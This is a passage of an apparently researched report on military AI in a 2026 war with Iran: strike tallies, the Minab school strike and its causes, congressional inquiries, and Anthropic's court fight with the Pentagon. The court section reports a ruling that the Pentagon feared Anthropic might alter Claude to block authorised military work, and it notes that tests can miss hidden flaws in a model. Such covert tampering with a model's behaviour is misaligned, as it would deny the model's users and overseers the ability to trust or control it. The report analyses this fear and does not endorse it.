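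Conley also said that his team had put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". A month earlier, Cooper had said that humans were always in the loop. The statements don't contradict each other, because Conley was describing how warnings were moved and Cooper how strikes were approved. But they do support the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli's complaint about the phrase "in the loop".

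The Washington Institute relays Cooper's view that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials in the article said the software had largely done what its makers designed it to do, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

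Officials have not given any figures on whether the software spared civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them".

### Counting the strikes

Published strike totals for the campaign seem to conflict, mainly because some cover only American strikes and others include Israel's. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) gives an estimate of 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, including the Israeli missiles that killed Khamenei. GovCIO Media & Research's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* attributes a wave of 900 strikes to CENTCOM and says all of them were carried out with one type of attack drone, which looks like a garbled version of the same number. The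 other counts in the table cover only American strikes.

| Period from 28 February | Count | Whose strikes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | about 900 strikes | US and Israeli | The New Arab |
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 targets | US | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 targets | US | C4ISRNET |
| To 11 March | more than 5,500 targets | US | DefenseScoop |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 targets | US | Klare |

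A figure of about 4,000 targets in the first four days also circulates, but its origin is unclear. It is compatible with Stanley's 2,000 if it includes both Israeli and American strikes, which would put Israel's share at about half. The 13,000 comes from a White House accounting of 8 April that included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets. *The New York Times* and other outlets published evidence of destroyed civilian buildings.

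US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day over the next three days, about 500 a day in the following week, and an average of about 280 a day from then until early April. The first-day figure is widely quoted, but it is the least useful guide to how fast AI can work, because planners had months to prepare those targets. The number they could hit in 24 hours depended on how many missiles and aircraft were in range.

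On 11 March, with 5,500 targets struck, President Trump reportedly told the news site Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces then struck about 7,500 more targets. Some of these must have been launchers and units that had moved, or sites that Iran had repaired. Staffs may also have moved on to less important sites because the software could always supply another list. The public record does not show which explanation accounts for more of the 7,500. In July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that the list had been "mostly exhausted".

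### Iraq in 2003 and the campaign against ISIS

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The 2003 invasion of Iraq does not support this claim. The US Air Force counted about 29,000 munitions that the coalition fired or dropped at nearly 20,000 aim points in roughly a month, or some 660 aim points a day. The American average in Iran was about 340 targets a day.

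An aim point is a single spot for a bomb to hit, and a large target can contain dozens. But according to Stanley's statement, American forces in Iran used little more than one munition per target, so a "target" in that count must often have been a single building or launcher. Targets and aim points are probably close enough as units for a rough comparison.

A fairer comparison would leave out the Iraqi ground forces, which made up almost four-fifths of the aim points in 2003. Pilots and troops found many of those as the armies met, and the United States had no invading army in Iran. That leaves about 4,300 aim points, or a little over 140 a day, for the government buildings, air defences and missile sites that a headquarters must research and approve beforehand. By that measure, the campaign in Iran was between two and three times as fast, which is a large increase but far less than tenfold.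 CSIS's figure may be true of the number of targets that a staff of a given size can prepare.

The pace of strikes in Iran looks far more extreme when compared with the war against ISIS, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria. The American-led coalition reported about 34,000 strikes between August 2014 and early 2019, or about 20 a day, though it could count several bombs on neighbouring targets as one strike. Much of the difference has little to do with software. ISIS had few fixed military sites, its fighters lived among civilians, and the coalition mostly bombed in support of local troops who advanced slowly through cities. Iran had bases, factories, ships and air defences that intelligence agencies had been cataloguing for decades.

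### What Israel did

Israeli officers have been more specific than American ones about some of their systems, but have said very little about how AI helps choose targets. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior military official describes a system called Tashan, which the air force uses to locate missile launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire. Another system, Rom, identifies hostile drones using radar and other sensors and alerts troops. AI also helps the air force plan and coordinate hundreds of strikes at the same time, which the official says would have been impossible a few years or even months earlier. The army has also begun to use AI agents in systems it will not identify.

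CTech's *From drones to warnings* reports a similar list from an official who briefed Israeli reporters, along with software that predicts where fragments of intercepted missiles will land. An AI division set up in December 2025 supplied these tools. The official said that the army does not let AI make decisions by itself, particularly about life and death. Most of the systems on the list are defensive or help with scheduling. Tashan is the exception. It works from a missile launch that has just happened, which is much better evidence than a resemblance to known enemy sites.

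The commander of Matzpen, a military software unit, told All Israel News that data processed by AI had influenced the flight paths of aircraft so that they concentrated on some targets over others. For security reasons, the commander did not explain how. The unit also helped to share intelligence with American forces.

The killing of Khamenei is the operation writers most often link to AI. The *Financial Times* reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras and used AI tools and algorithms of its own to sort a mass of data on Iran's leaders and their movements. According to the summary in The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, did most of the work, and the results let Israel track Khamenei to the Saturday meeting where its missiles killed him. A senior Israeli defence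 official confirmed the camera hacking to NPR, but NPR could not confirm the rest of the account (Michigan Public, 2026).

On this evidence, AI helped analysts learn where a particular man would be. They already knew whom they were looking for, and political leaders had to decide whether to kill him, so the killing is a poor example of a machine selecting a target, however much it relied on machines. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones of Newcastle University said the opening attack would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. He was inferring this from the speed and number of the strikes, three days into the war. Jones and Kinsella quote a former Mossad agent's claim that the killing took sixty seconds, but that figure leaves out the long surveillance that made the attack possible.

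Accounts of how Israel built its list of Iranian targets differ in how much attention they give AI. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that hundreds of intelligence staff, in teams specialising in subjects such as missile stocks or senior commanders, expanded the list by hundreds of percent after the twelve-day war of June 2025. A military source in the article explains the process at some length without mentioning AI. *The Economist*, as relayed by Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation*, reported that Israeli planners arrived at joint preparations with thousands of targets already matched to munitions, which astonished the Americans. A general who knew both countries' operations said Israel had given decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets "than I would ever have been given".

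Both accounts can be accurate if software proposed many of the targets and the teams then worked on them. The general's remark is the best available evidence that AI helped to generate Israel's targets in Iran, but it is one anonymous opinion, reported secondhand. It also seems to conflict with the assurance that the machines only support human decisions, although a system can draw up a list freely without having any role in approving it.

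Many commentators have assumed that Israel used Gospel and Lavender again. Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War* found no documented proof of this, but suspected it because of the speed and number of attacks. The inference is reasonable for Gospel, which recommends buildings and equipment as targets and could in principle work on Iranian bases. It is weaker for Lavender, which depended on mass surveillance of Gaza's population. There is no public evidence that Israel has comparable data on ordinary Iranians, or that it tried to hunt down junior members of Iran's forces one by one at home.

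### Autonomous weapons

No public evidence shows that either country used a weapon in Iran that selected its own targets. The most likely candidate is LUCAS, a cheap, slow American attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. It is modelled on Iran's Shahed. DefenseScoop reported that the opening strikes were the first confirmed combat use of American long-range drones of this type. A CENTCOM spokesman would not say how many were used. Like a cruise missile, such a drone normally flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

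Two remarks have encouraged the belief that some drones in Iran chose their own targets. Caine told reporters that the force had "a lot of autonomous systems", or drones and other equipment with "smart AI aspects", a description broad enough to include anything with an autopilot. Amir Husain, the co-author of a book on AI in war, told Angelo that some drones must operate without human guidance when an enemy jams their signals. A drone that has lost its link can still be heading for the place its operator chose. It becomes an autonomous weapon only if it then finds and chooses a target itself, and neither Caine nor Husain said that any drone in Iran had done so. The Pentagon has not published what software the drones carried or how they behaved under jamming, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

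## The Minab school strike and the first accounts of its cause, March 2026

The deadliest reported strike of the war destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. It came on the war's first morning, less than two hours after the first bombs fell on Tehran. The weapons were almost certainly Tomahawk cruise missiles, which normally fly to preset coordinates, so the debate about AI has focused on how the school got onto an American target list and why nobody removed it.

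### The school and the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school occupied a two-storey building that had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many early reports called it a girls' school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation from July, describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state bodies. The pupils were all civilians; some had parents at the base, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

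Satellite images show roughly when the school was separated from the base. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. A *Washington Post* analysis, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dates the wall to 2015, with separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The building was publicly identifiable as a school. Its outer walls were pink and blue. It also had a website with photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business listing, according to Reuters findings quoted by Airwars (2026).

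The missiles also hit a clinic in the compound, which would have been easier than the school to mistake for part of the base. NPR dates the clinic's wall to around 2024, and the Guard's commander-in-chief cut the ribbon when the clinic opened.

### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran, so the children were in class when the bombing of Tehran began at about 9:40. State media announced at 10:15 that schools would close, and the staff phoned parents to collect their children. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had begun calling parents on her own initiative, and they picked up 14 of her 22 pupils, according to testimony in the *LA Times* that Airwars summarises. She took the other eight to the schoolyard. The administration then told her to bring them to the prayer room, thinking it safer. A missile hit the prayer room and killed her and all eight children, while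 her classroom was left mostly intact.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45. Witnesses said it happened between 11:16 and 11:20, and one mother said the school called her at 11:08, so the later time is more likely.

Nobody has established how many missiles hit the school. An injured teacher described two, less than a minute apart, while Iran's education ministry said there were three. A Red Crescent doctor said that between the first and second explosions the principal moved pupils to the prayer room and phoned their parents, which suggests a longer gap. The gap matters because Futurism and other outlets repeated a charge that this was a "double tap", a second strike that hits survivors and rescuers. If the second missile came within a minute, it is likelier that planners assigned two missiles to the building to make sure of destroying it, as they often do.

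The attack also damaged 12 other structures in the Guard compound, according to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026), which judged the strike unlawful. In late March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examined two videos released by Iran's foreign ministry and concluded, partly from the position of the sun, that the missiles had arrived in two waves.

### Counting the dead

| Date | Deaths | Who gave the figure | Reported in |
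|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 40 | Iranian state broadcaster | Airwars |
| 28 February | at least 108 | Doctors at the local hospital | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 1 March | 149 students | Iran's education ministry | Airwars |
| Early March | 168 | Iranian state media | Airwars |
| By 11 March | at least 175 | Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 9 April | 156 | Minab's prosecutor | Airwars |
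| October | 157–168 | Airwars | Airwars |

The first counts were low because rescuers were still digging. Some later counts covered only students, while others included teachers, parents and passers-by. The explosions also left many bodies in pieces. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Officials working from remains could easily have counted one person twice, which may be why the prosecutor's investigation lowered the toll from 168 to 156. The prosecutor counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. It is unclear where the figure of 175 came from.

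Outsiders could check little of this at the time because Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet, and AP found that victims' families feared punishment for speaking. The government also used the figure of 168 politically. Its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and its footballers wore "#168" pins at the World Cup. The prosecutor's lower count is more believable because it contradicted a figure the state was still promoting.

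Airwars looked for an independent source for each name on the prosecutor's list and counted at least 157 deaths, including 123 children, none older than 13. AP cites that work and gives no final count of its own. At least one boy seems to be listed twice by Airwars, under slightly different spellings, so the minimum could still change by one or two. The best-supported estimate is about 156 deaths, including some 120 children.

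### Attribution to the United States

Israel's military denied involvement within two days. "I don't know who's responsible for the bombing," its spokesman told NPR, as Michigan Public reported. Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons expert at Middlebury College, thought an American strike was more likely because Minab is so far south and east. Online, some supporters of Iran's exiled royal family blamed a misfired Revolutionary Guard rocket. They cited a photograph showing snow-capped mountains, but Ali Noorani showed on X that it came from Zanjan, about 800 miles from Minab, as New Lines Magazine reported.

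Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. On 5 March, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible (Reuters report in Bangor Daily News, 2026). Two days later, with Hegseth standing beside him on Air Force One, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran" and called Iran's munitions very inaccurate.

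The next day Iran's Mehr news agency released a three-second video of a missile hitting the compound. Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* reported that Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile as a Tomahawk and worked out where the camera had been pointing. It also reported that AP independently confirmed the location. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump replied that the missile was "very generic" and sold to other countries. A few American allies own Tomahawks, but Iran does not.

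The video shows a missile hitting a building other than the school, probably the clinic, with smoke already rising from the area of the school (GBH, 2026), a detail many retellings leave out. Iranian media also published photographs of missile fragments with American-style serial numbers, but OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* reports that nobody could confirm where the fragments came from. The public evidence therefore established that the United States had bombed the compound, and made it very likely that the same attack had destroyed the school.

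On 11 March *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US at fault for the strike. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) reprints the story, which relies on unnamed officials and others briefed on the findings. They said officers at CENTCOM had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military building. Investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information, or why nobody had double-checked the old data.

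The *Washington Post* published a compatible but slightly different account the same day. One person told the *Post* that the building was on the approved target list as a factory. Another said a nearby arms depot was on the list, but did not know whether the missile had gone astray or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. Iranian media mention a furniture and household appliance workshop in the same complex, which could be where the word "factory" came from, though no official has said so.

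The *Post* also reported that every site in the DIA's database has a number and an agency assigned to maintain its information. The agency that should have kept the school's entry up to date was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. One person familiar with the process said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, and an official told NPR it would take months. Trump said he would accept its result, according to KPAX. By the end of March, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

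### The first dispute over AI

Many people suspected AI before they knew about the database. The press had just reported that Maven and Claude were suggesting targets in Iran, and the school had been hit on the first day. According to Futurism, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had played any part when a reporter asked. On 12 March ScheerPost (2026) ran a commentary whose headline stated as fact that AI had put the school on a kill list. It argued that such systems can generate thousands of targets and that Israel's Gospel had already done so in Gaza. This is a reason to ask whether AI selected the school, but it is not evidence that it did. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) more cautiously said only that the site's military past raised the possibility.

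The *Post* gave the suspicion somewhat more support by stating that Maven had identified the targets for Operation Epic Fury, which, taken literally, would include the school. But the same article quoted a former senior defence official who warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The United States had been drawing up Iranian targets for decades, the official said, and it would be surprising if the site "wasn't already on a target list". Planners had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the *Post*'s sources could not say whether the school was one of them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites a *New York Times* report that the strike had not necessarily involved the part of Maven that uses Claude.

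On 18 March the news site Semafor published the opposite explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. These sources reasoned that the base was a fixed site, so would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance and probably taken from a list CENTCOM had kept for years. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. According to this account, human analysts overlooked changes in the satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

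This account fits the preliminary inquiry and is probably right about where the error began. But much of it describes what normally happens to a target of this type, and none of the people quoted is reported to have seen the school's target folder. They could explain how such a building gets onto a target list without software, but could not rule out that Maven had ranked this one, chosen the missile for it or drafted its paperwork.

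Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. He may be right, but American forces had plenty of AI tools and still hit it. His sources' description of the final review suggests why. Human reviewers look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, the best tool for noticing a change, but they do so only after spotting something odd themselves. Reviewers who had no older picture to compare would have had little reason to ask.

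Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company who had no inside knowledge of the attack, had said earlier in the month that it was almost certainly a strike on the coordinates given and that AI was not the main problem. Air Force Times presented Semafor's report as confirmation of his view. Both accounts are plausible, but they rest largely on how such strikes usually work.

### A stale record in a fast system

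The March evidence suggests that human error and planning software may both have contributed to the strike, so neither "AI chose the school" nor "humans, not AI, were to blame" describes it very well. If the database listed the building as military, planning software could have ranked it, matched it with a missile and added it to the day's strikes while working as designed, and the missile would have hit its assigned coordinates exactly. No algorithm would have mistaken a school for a base, but the software would have carried an old human mistake into a new plan, in a format that a busy officer could easily take for current intelligence.

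Militaries made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The amount of checking each entry received may have changed by 2026. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the *Post* that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. With about 1,000 targets on the first day and 48 hours for the final review, a single team working around the clock would have had less than three minutes for each. The military presumably had many teams, but it has not said how many.

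Speed is a weaker excuse for errors in targets that planners had months to prepare, but they also had fewer people to catch such errors. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which help compile the no-strike lists, by 90%, and an official told Michigan Public that CENTCOM had one person left on that work. More staff might not have been enough. AP reported in July that an analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, but that the discovery did not reach the people who developed targets.

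On 27 March Chatham House noted that it was still unconfirmed whether AI had been used to plan or carry out the strike. Democrats in Congress had asked the Pentagon and were waiting for an answer. The Pentagon had not released the target folder, which should show when someone nominated the building and who last reviewed it, or Maven's logs, which might show what the software did with the entry.

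## How the concern spread in March and April 2026

Before the war, most of the worry about military AI came from arms-control campaigners, lawyers and some technology workers. In March 2026 it reached Congress and the courts, though people were often worried about different things. Members of Congress asked whether software had helped put the Minab school on a target list. Anthropic and its supporters were fighting the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which is known to have played a part in the bombing of Iran. It is much harder to say whether the general public became more worried, because pollsters have seldom asked about the kind of AI the military used in Iran.

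### Questions from Congress

On 11 March, 46 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Minab. According to Al-Monitor (2026), they were the whole Senate Democratic caucus except John Fetterman of Pennsylvania. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Peters (2026), they asked whether the military had used AI tools to plan or carry out the strikes on the school. They also asked how it was using AI elsewhere in Iran, how people checked "AI-generated targets", and what rules those people followed. They requested a copy of the procedures by 18 March. This was perhaps their most useful request, because written procedures would show whether an officer had to open the evidence behind a recommendation before approving it.

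More than 120 House members, all Democrats, sent Hegseth their own letter the next day. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), who led it, asked whether the military had used AI, "including the use of Maven Smart System", to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target's accuracy. They also asked whether AI had any role in "making legal determinations", a use that the press had reported but no official had confirmed. They requested answers by 20 March.

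Separately, the Office of Senator Warnock (2026) published a request for an inquiry by the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee. This request, too, included questions about how the military had selected the school and whether AI had played a role.

AI was a secondary subject in both letters. One of the ten numbered questions in the House letter was about AI, as was one of the six in the Senate letter, along with a line in another. Both letters dealt mainly with civilian deaths, Hegseth's remark about "no stupid rules of engagement" and his cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. The senators also called the conflict a war of choice that Congress had not authorised. Their letter is good evidence that Democrats wanted answers about AI, but it can't show how many of them would have asked if they had supported the war.

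A Pentagon spokesperson told NBC News that the strike was under investigation and that the department would reply to the House members directly. Admiral Cooper released his video about AI on the day of the Senate letter, but he did not explain in it how people checked a target. The Pentagon appears not to have answered the detailed questions publicly, although it may have answered some privately.

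Twenty-five senators complained in a letter on 13 July that Congress had still not received the Minab investigation, which investigators had reportedly submitted in April (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). By then the press had reported several failures in maintaining target records. The senators asked about databases, vetting and staffing, and did not mention AI.

On 25 March a group of senators also wrote to AI companies, asking what human oversight their models required in military use and whether they would tell Congress if the Pentagon used their products unlawfully. The companies had until 3 April to reply. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) described the senators as strong supporters of modernising national security, so not everyone asking these questions was hostile to military AI. In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a further letter about agreements, announced by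 the Pentagon on 1 May, to put more companies' AI on its classified networks.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The senators wrote to AI companies partly because of a contract dispute that had begun months before the war. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains both sides' accounts and Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers was fairly permissive, allowing, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

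In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's objections to autonomous killing and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He thought Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous killing. On surveillance, his main argument was that existing law was not written to address some of what AI can do with data on Americans, so requiring its use to be "lawful" would be a weak limit.

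The Pentagon held that the country's leaders decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael's best example was a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles could hardly accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

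A request for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because in practice it leaves the customer to decide whether a model is reliable enough. The law of war does not set an accuracy rate that a program must reach before a staff relies on it, and the Pentagon has no equivalent of its weapon reviews for decision-support software. Leaving this decision to the customer may be right for a military that tests its software thoroughly, but Hegseth's January strategy listed testing among the possible "blockers" to remove.

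Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

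Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed a little over an hour later with the supply-chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The first bombs fell on Tehran that night, Washington time.

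### Why Claude was in use in Iran anyway

Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying it during that time. The military had spent more than a year building Claude into its work on classified networks, including the Maven platform, and could not replace it quickly. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Both periods had run out by 11 September, when Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still completing the move.

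Anthropic also had not refused the kind of work Claude was reportedly doing, since neither restriction covered decision support. In the February statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but before the ban Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

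Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude existed only as contract terms, and the company could not have enforced them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses Claude, and it can't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It would probably have learned of any breach from news reports.

### The court cases

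Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to exclude it. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, writing that they appeared "designed to punish" the company. Tillman (2026) reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* that the government would appeal.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed about the urgency and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) identifies that law as a procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing "during an active military conflict". That conflict was the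 war in Iran, where the military was reportedly relying on the product that the designation excluded.

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and that in April officials were discussing with Anthropic the use of its new model, Mythos, in cybersecurity. Neither fits well with a real fear of sabotage. After the ruling, Anthropic told Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) that it wanted to work with the government on AI for national security, so it was not leaving the defence business on principle.

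On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to keep it out of defence work.

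Lin's account of the facts suggests this fear was weakly supported, although the two courts applied different laws. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, so it would have to tamper with a new version before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before they approve it. Tests can miss a hidden flaw in any company's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind. The remaining issue was distrust of the company, and the Washington majority gave the defense secretary more discretion to act on that distrust than Lin did.

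Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to be public, so at the start of December 2026 the government had lost under one law and was winning under the other. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to help choose targets.

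### Technology workers and customers

Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same two uses. Hundreds of people signed within days. The letter came out before the first strike on Iran, though later accounts of a backlash against AI in the war sometimes include it.

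Some Google and OpenAI employees also supported Anthropic in court. They filed a brief on 13 March "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It was unusual for employees to defend a direct competitor in this way, but they also had some self-interest, because the Pentagon could have made the same demand of their employers next.

The other briefs for Anthropic came from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, several technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. They can't all have had the same worry, because a trade association, whatever its view of AI in war, has reason to fear a government that can ruin a supplier over a contract.

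OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised safeguards as "safety theater". Users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans.

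App downloads are poor evidence of concern about the bombing of Iran. Downloading an app takes little effort, the surge began when the war did, and much of the anger was about surveillance at home. Anyone who switched to Claude to protest the use of AI in the war was switching to a model that was reportedly helping to plan the strikes. The choice between companies was also less clear than it looked. In September, Biddle (2026) published military records about OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

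Workers in the industry had also protested before. About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, far more than signed the new one in its first days, and Google gave up its Maven contract afterwards. In 2026 the Pentagon had several willing suppliers, and by May it had signed its new agreements for classified work.

### What polls can and cannot show

The longest-running international poll on the subject is about autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos told respondents that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones, whose targets people choose. It then asked whether they supported or opposed using the weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries were opposed. Opposition was 61% in 26 countries in late 2018 and 62% in 28 countries in late 2020, when 21% were in favour. In the United States, it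 rose from 52% in late 2018 to 55% in late 2020.

Those figures suggest a small rise at most, and part of it may come from changes in which countries were surveyed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, paid for the later two rounds, though the question seems fair. Ipsos used online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach better-educated people in cities.

These opinions may also be less firm than they seem. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, ran survey experiments on Americans while an academic and published the results in 2016. Opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he told people that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them, which are arguments governments make in wartime.

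A more basic problem is that Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons, while the software used in Iran was decision support. Someone could oppose autonomous weapons but be comfortable with decision-support software. Another person could be untroubled by a missile that picks out an enemy radar but alarmed by an officer who approves a bombing in 20 seconds. The poll would record the first person as worried and the second as content, even though only the second is worried about the kind of software used in Iran.

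Opposition to the war was easier to measure than concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,282 American adults, taken on the war's first weekend, 27% approved of the strikes and 43% disapproved. The pollsters asked about the decision to go to war, and people had many reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to AI.

General unease about AI is better documented, and most of its recent growth came well before 2026. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed about level, at 50% in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew's question does not mention war, so that 50% can include people worried about losing their jobs to chatbots as well as people worried about AI-generated target lists.

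The common description of "growing" public concern rests on letters, lawsuits, protests and press coverage, all of which increased in March 2026. In April, the campaigner Anna Hehir and the neuroscientist Uri Maoz each published an article against current practice. This evidence shows that organised criticism grew and that more powerful people took it up. It is plausible that ordinary opinion moved the same way after the deaths at Minab, but no pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about AI in targeting both before and after 28 February. A single poll from that spring could show that many people were uneasy, but not that their number had increased.

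### The Red Cross, the Pope and the United Nations

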